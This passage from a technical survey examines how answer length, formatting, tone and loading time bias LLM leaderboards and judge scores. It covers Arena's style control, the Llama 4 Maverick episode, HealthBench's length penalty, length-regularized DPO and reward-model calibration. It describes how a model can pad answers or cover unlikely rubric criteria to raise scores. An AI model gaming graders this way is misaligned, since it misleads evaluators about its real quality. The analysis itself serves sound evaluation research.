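$$z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

The fraction is about 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which are nearly the same length, and about 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other. AlpacaEval's formula uses the absolute difference, so within one pair of models it would treat both cases alike. The fraction is less suitable for counting headers, because one header against none and ten against none both give the maximum value of 1. The outer function, "normalize", puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

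AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while style control uses the same coefficients for all models. Sharing coefficients helps with models that almost always write more than their opponents, since votes on other models also help estimate the effect of length. It also prevents the odd result that Tsai and colleagues found, in which length control pushed two closely related models in opposite directions. However, this approach assumes that extra length earns every model the same bonus, whether it is padding or useful detail.

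### How much each feature mattered

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different sets of features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient eight times that of lists, and LMSYS describes all the formatting effects as second-order. Assuming that "normalize" gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins 56% of the time.

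That is enough to reverse a close contest. Suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against model B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer but formatted the same way. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of 0.20 in strength. Length accounts for 0.25, so B is slightly stronger after the correction, and A's predicted win rate at equal length is 49%.

The formatting coefficients shrink a lot once the regression includes length. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031. Answers with lists tend to be long, so when the regression leaves out length, the list coefficient includes part of length's effect. Any feature that the regression still omits can distort the coefficients in the same way.

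| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts, uncorrected → all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 → 7 |
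| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Controlling for these four features mostly resolves the two puzzles. GPT-4o-mini drops five places overall and seven on hard prompts, while Claude 3 Opus rises six places overall and seven on hard prompts. The leader stays first, so its rank didn't depend on these features.

Length matters most for the average vote, but not for every model. Correcting for formatting alone lifts Claude 3 Opus by eight places, compared with two for length alone, probably because it used little formatting. The two corrections cancel out for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some changes in rank exaggerate the change in strength. Five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a modest loss of strength could move a model down several places.

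### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. In the announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Meta attributed that score to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download.

The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked fifth with style control. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena also added the public version to its leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

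In the statement Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules for developers as a result.

If the two versions had the same knowledge, style control removed only a small part of what the tuning had gained. It lowered the experimental version by three places, while the public version ranked 30 places lower. This comparison is rough. The versions may also have differed in substance, and The Decoder notes that many models' scores were nearly the same. It also doesn't specify whether the public version's 32nd place was with style control.

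The gap probably remains in part because the regression had no term for emojis or tone. When nearly all of a model's answers share a trait that the regression omits, the regression can't separate the trait's effect on votes from the model's strength. A model that wins votes with a cheerful tone therefore still gets credit for those votes after the correction.

Meta may also have searched for a version that voters liked. Researchers from Cohere, Stanford, MIT and Ai2 reported that the company privately tested 27 variants before the release and published only the best score, according to the newsletter *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*. LMArena disputed the study, saying it contained inaccuracies. Choosing among 27 variants is a form of best-of-n in which the candidates are whole models. Variants of one model probably differ more in how they answer than in what they know, so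 choosing this way would tend to favour whichever style of answer voters like.

### Emojis and tone

In 2025, LMArena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression, which *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes as "sentiment control". Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the conversation and assigns the chatbot's tone to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions are to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter, so a polite answer about a disaster shouldn't count as negative.

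The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose tone was more neutral, rose noticeably. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena removed the formatting features from the regression.

Very positive answers won 64% of their contests with neutral answers and 78% with negative ones. But very negative answers also won 54% of their contests with neutral answers and 65% with mildly negative ones. Arena suggests that these votes come from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh reply. If so, the tone is part of doing the task well, and correcting for it also removes some of the credit for following the request.

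The win rates don't isolate tone either, because developers who trained their models to be friendlier may have improved them in other ways at the same time. The classifier is another language model judging text, so it adds errors of its own.

LMArena planned to add sentiment control to every leaderboard category, but there is little sign that it became standard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry on sentiment control, and Arena's public data include only versions with and without style control.

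### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built into a chat application. While a user is talking to one model, the application occasionally offers a second answer from another, hidden model. The user chooses one answer, or marks both as good or both as bad. Length had a large effect in the raw votes. Models won 20% of the time when their answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other model's, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

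Scale AI's regression controls for differences in token count, number of markdown elements, and loading time. It uses plain differences, whereas LMSYS uses proportions. It also includes a term for whether a model was already taking part in the conversation, which could give that model an advantage.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
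| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length correction. OpenAI's o3 gained four places when Scale AI controlled for markdown alone. Scale AI used o3's raw API output, which often lacked markdown, and did not prompt the model to format its answers. The markdown correction therefore adjusted for the test setup as well as for users' preference for formatting.

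Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they take the delay as a sign of careful thought. A simpler explanation is that some models are slow because they think for longer, which improves their answers. If so, controlling for loading time partly penalizes a model for the thinking that made its answer good. This may not have mattered much in Showdown, because the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones only on harder prompts, which were uncommon. The same correction could be a serious mistake on a leaderboard for difficult technical work.

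### Arena's settings in late 2026

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to the description of its public dataset. The rankings for web development, images and video have no style-controlled version. The controlled ranking appears to be the default for text, since LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores, labels it the "default view" in its records from October 2026.

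Search is an exception. According to its changelog, Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search in August 2025 because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This is good evidence against treating a style coefficient as a fixed measure of human taste. Within ordinary chat, the coefficients do seem fairly stable, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025.

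Arena has also used the regression to correct for biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to the text, vision, search and document rankings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code for the calculation public.

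The choice of default matters because the leading models are so close. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 is worth about 43 points. In the figures LLM Reference collected for the text ranking of 22 October 2026, only 37 points separated first place from 27th. If length still has an effect similar to that in 2024, habitually writing longer answers could raise a model's score by more than that gap.

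### Style that improves the answer

All these corrections rely on observational data. Nobody randomized the answers' length or formatting, so a coefficient measures how votes vary with a feature, not what would happen if a developer changed only that feature.

Like AlpacaEval's length correction, the regression can remove credit for useful content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes the answer longer and can also make it correct. Headers and lists can also be useful, for instance in instructions for repairing a bicycle.

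Arena could run a controlled experiment that shows some voters an answer with its formatting and others the same words as plain text, much as Zhang and colleagues did with language-model judges. Adding a padded version would show how much voters favor padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, but the corrections it has published since then still rely on ordinary votes.

Even a perfectly measured coefficient would be an average over voters with different tastes. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed Arena's votes the way economists analyse demand for competing products, and found that tastes differed significantly, mainly over stylistic features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. If half of the voters rewarded long answers and the other half disliked them equally strongly, length would influence every vote, but the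 average coefficient would be close to zero and style control would change almost nothing.

### Human votes and judge scores as targets

Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a language-model judge instead of human voters, offers the same type of style control. The regression is the same, but its coefficients measure the judge's preferences. An evaluator can't reuse Arena's coefficients, because judges and people respond differently to features such as emojis and links.

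The reason to correct for formatting also differs between human votes and model judges. An Arena vote records which response a person preferred. If people like lists because lists are easier to read, the uncorrected ranking is the better guide to which chatbot they will like, and the style-controlled ranking is a narrower comparison of content. A model judge's preference for bold text matters only to the extent that readers share it.

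So an evaluator who uses a judge to predict human votes should remove only the difference between the two tastes:

$$\gamma_{\text{excess}} = \gamma_{\text{judge}} - \gamma_{\text{people}}$$

Suppose the length coefficient is 0.30 for the judge and 0.25 for people, measured on the same scale. To predict human votes, one would then subtract only the 0.05 difference. Ordinary style control subtracts the whole 0.30, which makes sense only if the goal is to rank content and ignore presentation. A style-controlled judge score should therefore be checked against Arena's style-controlled ranking, because the uncorrected ranking still includes people's preference for length.

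A judge is a single rater with fairly consistent scoring, so one set of coefficients may describe it better than it would a crowd. But the coefficients apply only to that judge with that prompt. A new prompt can change a judge's length bias, as it did for GPT-4o in Soumik's padding test, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt needs to refit the regression.

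## Length penalties, length limits and length-matched comparisons

Length-controlled win rates and style control estimate the effect of length from hundreds or thousands of verdicts, but choices between two candidates in a search often have to be made with far fewer. Simpler corrections work on a single answer or pair of answers. An evaluator can subtract points for length, reject answers above a limit, or compare only answers of similar length.

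### Four ways to charge for length

Suppose a judge gives an answer the score $S$, and the answer has length $L$. A linear penalty subtracts $\lambda$ points for each unit of length above a reference length $L_0$:

$$S' = S - \lambda\,(L - L_0)$$

Answers shorter than $L_0$ earn a bonus at the same rate. Changing $L_0$ raises or lowers every score equally, so only the rate $\lambda$ affects which answer wins.

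A threshold penalty charges for length above $L_0$ but gives no bonus below it:

$$S' = S - \lambda\,\max(0,\ L - L_0)$$

A hard cap leaves the score alone up to a maximum length and gives anything longer a score of zero:

$$S' = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

A Pareto search treats length as a second objective and never combines it with the score. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining candidates range from short answers with modest scores to long answers with high scores.

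These rules can select different answers from the same three. In the table, the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters, the reference length and the threshold are both 2,000 characters, and the cap is 3,000. Bold marks the answer each rule selects.

| Answer | Length (characters) | Judge's score | Linear | Threshold | Hard cap | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 59 | **60.5** | 59.0 | 59 | kept |
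| B | 3,000 | 62 | 59.1 | 59.1 | **62** | kept |
| C | 4,500 | 67 | 59.7 | **59.7** | 0 | kept |

The linear penalty selects A only because of its bonus for short answers. The cap selects B because it doesn't penalize length below the limit, which encourages a search to use the whole allowance. The Pareto search keeps all three, so someone still has to choose among them. It also doesn't stop length growth by itself, since the highest-scoring candidate always survives, however long it is. Its advantage is that it keeps answers like B, which no linear penalty would select. C wins if the penalty is below 1.33 points per 500 characters, and A wins if it is higher.

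### The break-even rule

Under a linear penalty, the longer of two answers wins if its extra score exceeds the charge for its extra length:

$$\Delta S > \lambda\,\Delta L$$

A penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters subtracts 2.94 points for another 1,000 characters, so an addition of that length raises the penalized score only if it raises the judge's score by more than 2.94 points. If the judge gives 4 points for 1,000 characters of padding, the penalized score rises by 1.06 points, the same as it would for 1,000 characters of facts that earned 4 points. The penalty therefore discourages length without removing the judge's bias.

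When extra text brings diminishing returns, the rule also predicts where a search will stop. Suppose the score grows with the logarithm of length, $S = a + b \ln L$. The next character is then worth $b/L$, which falls to the penalty rate at

$$L^* = \frac{b}{\lambda}$$

If doubling an answer's length adds 7 points, $b$ is about 10.1, and with a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters the adjusted score peaks at roughly 3,400 characters. With a judge that adds 10 points per doubling, the peak moves to about 4,900 characters, so a penalty rate that suits one judge can be too low or too high for another. Halving the rate doubles the length at which the adjusted score peaks.

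The earlier drift formula suggests how to set the rate. Among the candidates in one round, let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation of the scores, $s$ that of the lengths and $r$ the correlation between them. The best straight-line prediction of score from length has the slope

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{r\,\sigma_S}{s}$$

A penalty at this rate brings the correlation between length and the adjusted score to zero, so selection alone no longer adds length on average. With $r = 0.3$, a score spread of 10 points and a length spread of 150 tokens, $\lambda_0$ is 2 points per 100 tokens.

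This rate can overcorrect for useful detail, as the length-controlled win rate can, and it doesn't offset the text that a rewriter adds by default. If every rewrite adds 50 tokens and the program picks the best of eight, the rate has to be about 3.5 points per 100 tokens to hold length constant. At that rate, the penalty on some useful text is larger than the gain in score from including it.

### HealthBench's length adjustment

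OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, published in April 2026, applies a linear length penalty at a published rate. The benchmark contains 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. A grader model checks each answer against physician-written criteria, some of which carry negative weights. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive weight.

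Length can raise such a score even if the grader judges every single criterion correctly, because a longer answer has more chances to meet one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for the adjustment, along with the concern that developers could use long answers to raise scores without making a model more useful. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rule is

$$S' = S - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

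where $L$ is the number of characters in the final answer. An answer of 3,000 characters loses 2.94 points, and an answer of 1,500 gains 1.47. The tested models don't learn about the penalty from their prompts.

OpenAI deducts 2.99 points per 500 characters on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. The system card refers to the paper that introduced HealthBench Professional for the reasoning behind these numbers. These uneven values look like estimates from data, probably of how quickly scores rise with length on each version. The low rate for Consensus would fit this explanation, since all the models already score around 95 there and have little to gain by writing more.

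Other evaluators need to apply the rule in the right order. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study that runs several medical benchmarks, adjusts every grade first, then averages the 4,200 grades for each model, and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100. With a linear rule and no limit on individual scores, a model's result depends only on its average raw score and average length. A model can therefore write more on questions where it can meet many criteria and less on the others. Taken literally, the rule would give a blank answer 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard.

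The length penalty is also small compared with the points available for a single criterion. Suppose a rubric has 30 positive points and one criterion is worth 5 of them. Meeting that criterion raises the answer's score by 16.7 points, while adding a 300-character paragraph lowers it by 0.88. Adding the paragraph raises the expected score if it has more than about a 5% chance of meeting the criterion and doesn't trigger a negative one. A model can still gain by covering many unlikely possibilities, though less than it could without the penalty.

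### Raw and adjusted scores of recent models

OpenAI publishes the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length together, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the score. The table combines figures from the GPT-5.6 system card with the GPT-6 Astra figures, which OpenAI corrected on 22 September 2026 after finding a misconfigured test.

| Model | Professional: raw | Length (characters) | Adjusted | HealthBench: raw | Length (characters) | Adjusted |
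|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

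On HealthBench Professional, adjusting for length doesn't change the order of these models. GPT-6 Astra scored 11 raw points higher than GPT-5.5 with answers about 600 characters shorter, so longer answers can't explain its lead.

On the original HealthBench, the length adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score. GPT-6 Astra scores below GPT-5 before the adjustment and slightly above it afterward, but GPT-5 would stay ahead if the penalty were below about 2.7 points per 500 characters. OpenAI considers the original benchmark close to its noise ceiling for leading models and recommends the Professional version, which is reasonable because the adjusted scores are so close.

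The penalty rate can also determine which company's model ranks higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a medical language model, reports HealthBench Professional scores graded by GPT-5-mini. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the length adjustment, but GPT-5.6 Sol led by 59.1 to 57.8 after it. The deductions imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,460 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,120. The two models would tie if the penalty were 1.19 points per 500 characters.

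OpenAI's rate is 1.47, so a modest change to it would reverse the order of two leading models. OpenAI published the rate before it released GPT-5.6, so it didn't choose the rate to win this comparison. But it could have taken the rate into account while developing the model. A 1.3-point lead that depends on the rate is weak evidence of which model gives clinicians better answers.

Training can raise a rubric score by making answers longer, even when nobody optimizes for the benchmark. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on medical answers written by a larger model. One model, Apertus-70B, improved from 39.4% to 49.3% on HealthBench, but its answers also became longer. With a length adjustment, its score rose only from 35.7% to 40.3%. The gain remained statistically significant after this adjustment for four of the six models.

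A fixed penalty per character removes about half of Apertus-70B's improvement, but that half wasn't necessarily padding. On four of the models, including this one, completeness scores rose by 19 to 32 points and accuracy scores by only 4 to 7. A more complete answer has to be longer, and the penalty lowers its score whether or not a patient needed the added information. But Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that communication quality fell for four of the six models, which suggests that some of the text hindered communication.

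### Length terms in a prompt optimizer

A prompt optimizer's objective can have separate penalties for the length of the output and the length of the prompt:

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[S(y_i) - \lambda\,L(y_i)\big] - \mu\,L(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the model's output for test item $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the penalty rates for output length and prompt length. $\mu$ can be low if the only objection to a long prompt is the processing it requires. But $\mu$ can't replace $\lambda$, since a short prompt can produce long outputs.

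The optimizer normally uses $J$ only to select a winner. The model that rewrites the prompts receives the penalty only if the developer includes it in the critique, for example by reporting that the last output was 1,400 characters over target and lost 4 points as a result. Without this feedback, the rewriter will keep proposing long candidates, and the optimizer can only select the least bad of them. An instruction to make minimal changes, as in the PrefPO variant, limits the rewriter's edits but does not change the judge's preference for longer outputs.

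Published results for an automatic prompt optimizer with an explicit length term are hard to find. In the closest case, a team revised its prompts by hand while watching a length-adjusted score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe the medical system, in which several language-model agents, mostly built on Google's Gemini, work on each question in turn. Both work for TietAI, which sells the platform the system runs on.

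They knew about HealthBench Professional's length penalty and designed the last version of their system around it. Their earlier answers had average rubric scores of 0.47 below 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. If those figures exclude the penalty, the middle group does best under the break-even rule, because going from 2,500 to 4,500 characters adds 3 points to the rubric score but 5.9 points to the penalty. They told the agent that writes the final answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and another agent to trim anything above 3,000. They told both agents to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds, warning signs and other clinical details.

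The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grader rose from 61.7% to 62.7%. The new average is close to the limit, as one would expect when the penalty for length below it is relatively small.

The cap seems to have removed some clinical content, although Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that it did not, because the number of answers with a score of zero fell from 83 to 80. They calculate that the shorter answers reduced penalties by 4.7 points, but the total rose by only 1.1, so the score before the penalty must have dropped by about 3.6 points. The grader had therefore given credit for some of what the agents deleted. The deleted text had earned roughly 1.1 points per 500 characters, less than the 1.47-point penalty, so cutting it was a good decision under this scoring rule.

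The improvement is also smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about 2.3 points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same two versions, the score fell from 67.7% to 65.9%. Cruz and Rey-Blanco take this as a sign that the graders disagree about the value of longer answers, but this follows only if both scores include the penalty.

Their objections to the penalty itself are more convincing. A per-character penalty also applies to references, caveats and warnings about a particular patient's other medicines. They suggest asking clinicians how quality changes with length, testing whether a curve fits that relationship better than a straight line, and leaving references out of the character count. They also argue that a company that runs a benchmark and competes on it should publish its models' individual answers so that others can regrade them.

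### Penalties during training

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward. The model then learns to add text only where the addition tends to increase the original reward by more than it increases the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward to subtract from, so the penalty has to enter its formula. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a version that does this. Ordinary DPO measures how much more likely the trained model makes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ than the starting model did:

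$$h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(h(y_w) - h(y_l))$, the negative log of the Bradley-Terry formula with $h$ in place of strength.

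Now suppose the model should maximize the reward minus $\alpha$ for every token. For the best possible model, the reward that explains people's choices is $h(y) + \alpha|y|$, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the length-regularized loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The length term acts as a penalty even though it is added. If the preferred answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. For example, without the length term, a pair has a weight of 0.5 in the update at the start of training. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01 and answers that differ by 100 tokens, the weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer is longer and rises to 0.73 if it is shorter.

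The length term works as it does in style control, except that a developer has to choose $\alpha$ instead of estimating it from votes. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a meaningful improvement in length-controlled performance.

Preference data may not be the only reason answers get longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. DPO adds up a term for every token, so a long answer can affect training more than a short one. The paper's method, LD-DPO, calculates an answer's likelihood differently so that the extra length counts for less. Models trained with it wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter than those from existing methods and performed better, especially on reasoning. If that holds generally, much of the length that ordinary DPO adds is useless to the reader.

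Where a program can check the answer, a developer can restrict the penalty to correct ones. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c\,(1 - \lambda L)$$

As long as $\lambda L$ stays below 1, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, regardless of length. An ordinary length penalty also applies to wrong answers, which can teach a model to give up quickly on hard problems. Penalizing length only in correct answers doesn't transfer easily to blog posts or medical advice, where a judge's score is the only evidence of quality and may depend on length.

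### AdapAlpaca and references of similar length

A length penalty requires choosing how much to deduct for extra length. Length-matched comparisons avoid this choice by pairing each answer with another of about the same length. AdapAlpaca compares each tested answer with the GPT-4 reference answer in the same length range. The judge can still favour longer answers, but neither answer in a pair is much longer than the other.

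Hu and colleagues tested this with the three prompts they had used on AlpacaEval, and again asked people to make the same comparisons as the judge. The last column repeats the length-controlled rate from AlpacaEval.

| Prompt | People, matched length | Judge, matched length | Length-controlled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Quality enhancement | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

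With length-matched references, the judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of people's, whereas on ordinary AlpacaEval they differed by three to five points. People preferred the concise answers to GPT-4's usual ones 10.8% of the time, but preferred them to references of similar length 29.6% of the time. Much of the concise answers' disadvantage with human readers therefore came from their length, or from the content they had no room for.

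The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so people's choices between length-matched answers are a fairer test of it than their choices between answers of different lengths. On this test, its errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, down from as much as 24, although it still ranks the detailed and quality-enhanced answers in the wrong order.

AdapAlpaca compares answers of different lengths with different references, and these vary in quality. GPT-4's shortest references had lost most of their comparisons with its usual answers. A terse model is therefore compared with weaker references than a wordy one, and two models with the same win rate may not be equally good. A search might also improve its score by moving to a length range where the references are weak.

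### Rewriting summaries to a word budget

An evaluator can also change the answers themselves until their lengths match. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* did this for the 200 articles whose longer summaries had won about 74% of the decided comparisons. Every summary had to have a tenth as many words as its article, give or take 10%. The researchers used an existing method called Divide-Verify-Refine:

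1. The model writes a summary.
2. A program counts the words. If the count is within the permitted range, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, the model learns its word count, the target and the difference, and writes a new version. It gets no advice on what to add or cut.
4. After five failed versions, the loop starts again in a new conversation with a stated limit of 80% of the target, and 60% in later restarts. The program still checks against the true target.
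5. After 100 versions, the loop stops and keeps the closest one.

Only four of the 800 summaries reached the last step, and all four were within 17% of their target. The four models differed widely in how much rewriting their summaries needed.

| Model | First drafts within range | Median length of first draft, relative to target | Average number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.43 |
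| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.43 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.80 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.11 |

A low share of first drafts within range doesn't always lead to more rewriting. Qwen met the target on the first draft far more often than Kimi, but a few of Qwen's articles needed a very large number of attempts.

After matching, the longer summary won about 57% of decided comparisons (54.7% to 59.1% across the four judges). The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the correlation between length difference and verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Verdicts were therefore still related to length, perhaps because the permitted range let one summary include an extra detail.

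The drop from 74% to 57% is not a direct measure of verbosity bias, because most of the failed first drafts were too short. The original prompt asked for "at most" a certain number of words, and GLM typically used less than a quarter of its allowance. The loop gave these summaries room for facts they had left out, so better content may be part of the reason they then won more often. The study included no human judgments that could separate the effect of better content from verbosity bias.

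Summaries with the same number of words can still differ in how much information they contain. Of the four criteria in the study, informativeness had the least stable verdicts, even with the best judging procedure. When the judges had to pick an overall winner between two matched summaries, they often chose by position. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the result for 24% to 53% of the pairs.

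### The cost of matching inside a search

The four models needed an average of 3.4 versions per summary, or about 2,750 versions for 800 summaries. A prompt optimizer that tests eight prompts on 20 items in each of ten rounds would need 1,600 outputs without length matching and about 5,500 with it, at that average. The total would be about 2,300 with a model that controls length as well as GPT-OSS-120b, and about 8,200 with one like GLM-4.5-Air. The judge doesn't have to read the rejected versions, since counting words is enough, but it should see each accepted pair in both orders because its verdicts can change with the order.

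Discarding unmatched pairs avoids the rewriting but wastes outputs. If lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, only about 19% of independent pairs are within 50 tokens of each other. Preparing reference answers in several length ranges, as in AdapAlpaca, takes less work in a long search because the developer can reuse them for every candidate prompt. With 20 items and five ranges, the developer needs 100 reference answers.

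Rewriting also has a drawback in a prompt search, because the judge scores the rewritten answers instead of what the prompt produces by itself. A prompt that leads to answers three times too long can still win if the rewriting loop shortens them well, but the long answers return once the developer uses that prompt without the loop. To avoid this, the developer can keep the loop in the finished product, which multiplies the compute needed for every answer, or penalize the length of the first draft in the search objective.

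## Removing the length trend from reward-model scores

The right length penalty depends on the reward model's scale. One point per 1,000 characters is a large penalty when scores run from −5 to 5, and almost nothing when they run into the hundreds. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the penalty from the scores themselves. They measure how a reward model's scores change with length over many answers, then subtract that trend before anyone optimizes against the scores.

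### Fitting and subtracting the trend

The method assumes that a reward has two parts:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the score that answer $x$ receives, $r^*(x)$ is the score it would receive without the bias, and $b(|x|)$ is a bonus that depends only on the answer's length in characters. To estimate the bonus, Huang and colleagues use locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each length and can therefore follow a curve:

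1. Score a large set of answers and record their lengths.
2. For each answer, find the answers closest to it in length, by default the closest third of the set.
3. Give each neighbour the weight $(1-(d/d_{\max})^3)^3$, where $d$ is its difference in length and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such difference among the neighbours. Close neighbours count most and the farthest counts for nothing.
4. Fit a weighted straight line of reward against length, and read off its value at the answer's own length.
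5. Repeat the fit three times, each time giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from the fitted value.
6. Subtract the final fitted value from the answer's score.

For 300,000 answers this takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Suppose the neighbours of a 1,000-character answer have 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 characters and rewards of 1.4, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.6. The fitted line passes through 2.0 at 1,000 characters, so an answer of that length loses 2.0 points. Suppose a similar fit gives 3.0 at 2,000 characters. The table subtracts these values from the rewards of answers to two questions.

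| Question | Answer | Length | Reward | Trend | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does bread rise? | A clear explanation | 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Why does bread rise? | The same explanation, given twice | 2,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| How do I mend a puncture? | Instructions with two steps missing | 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| How do I mend a puncture? | Complete instructions | 2,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

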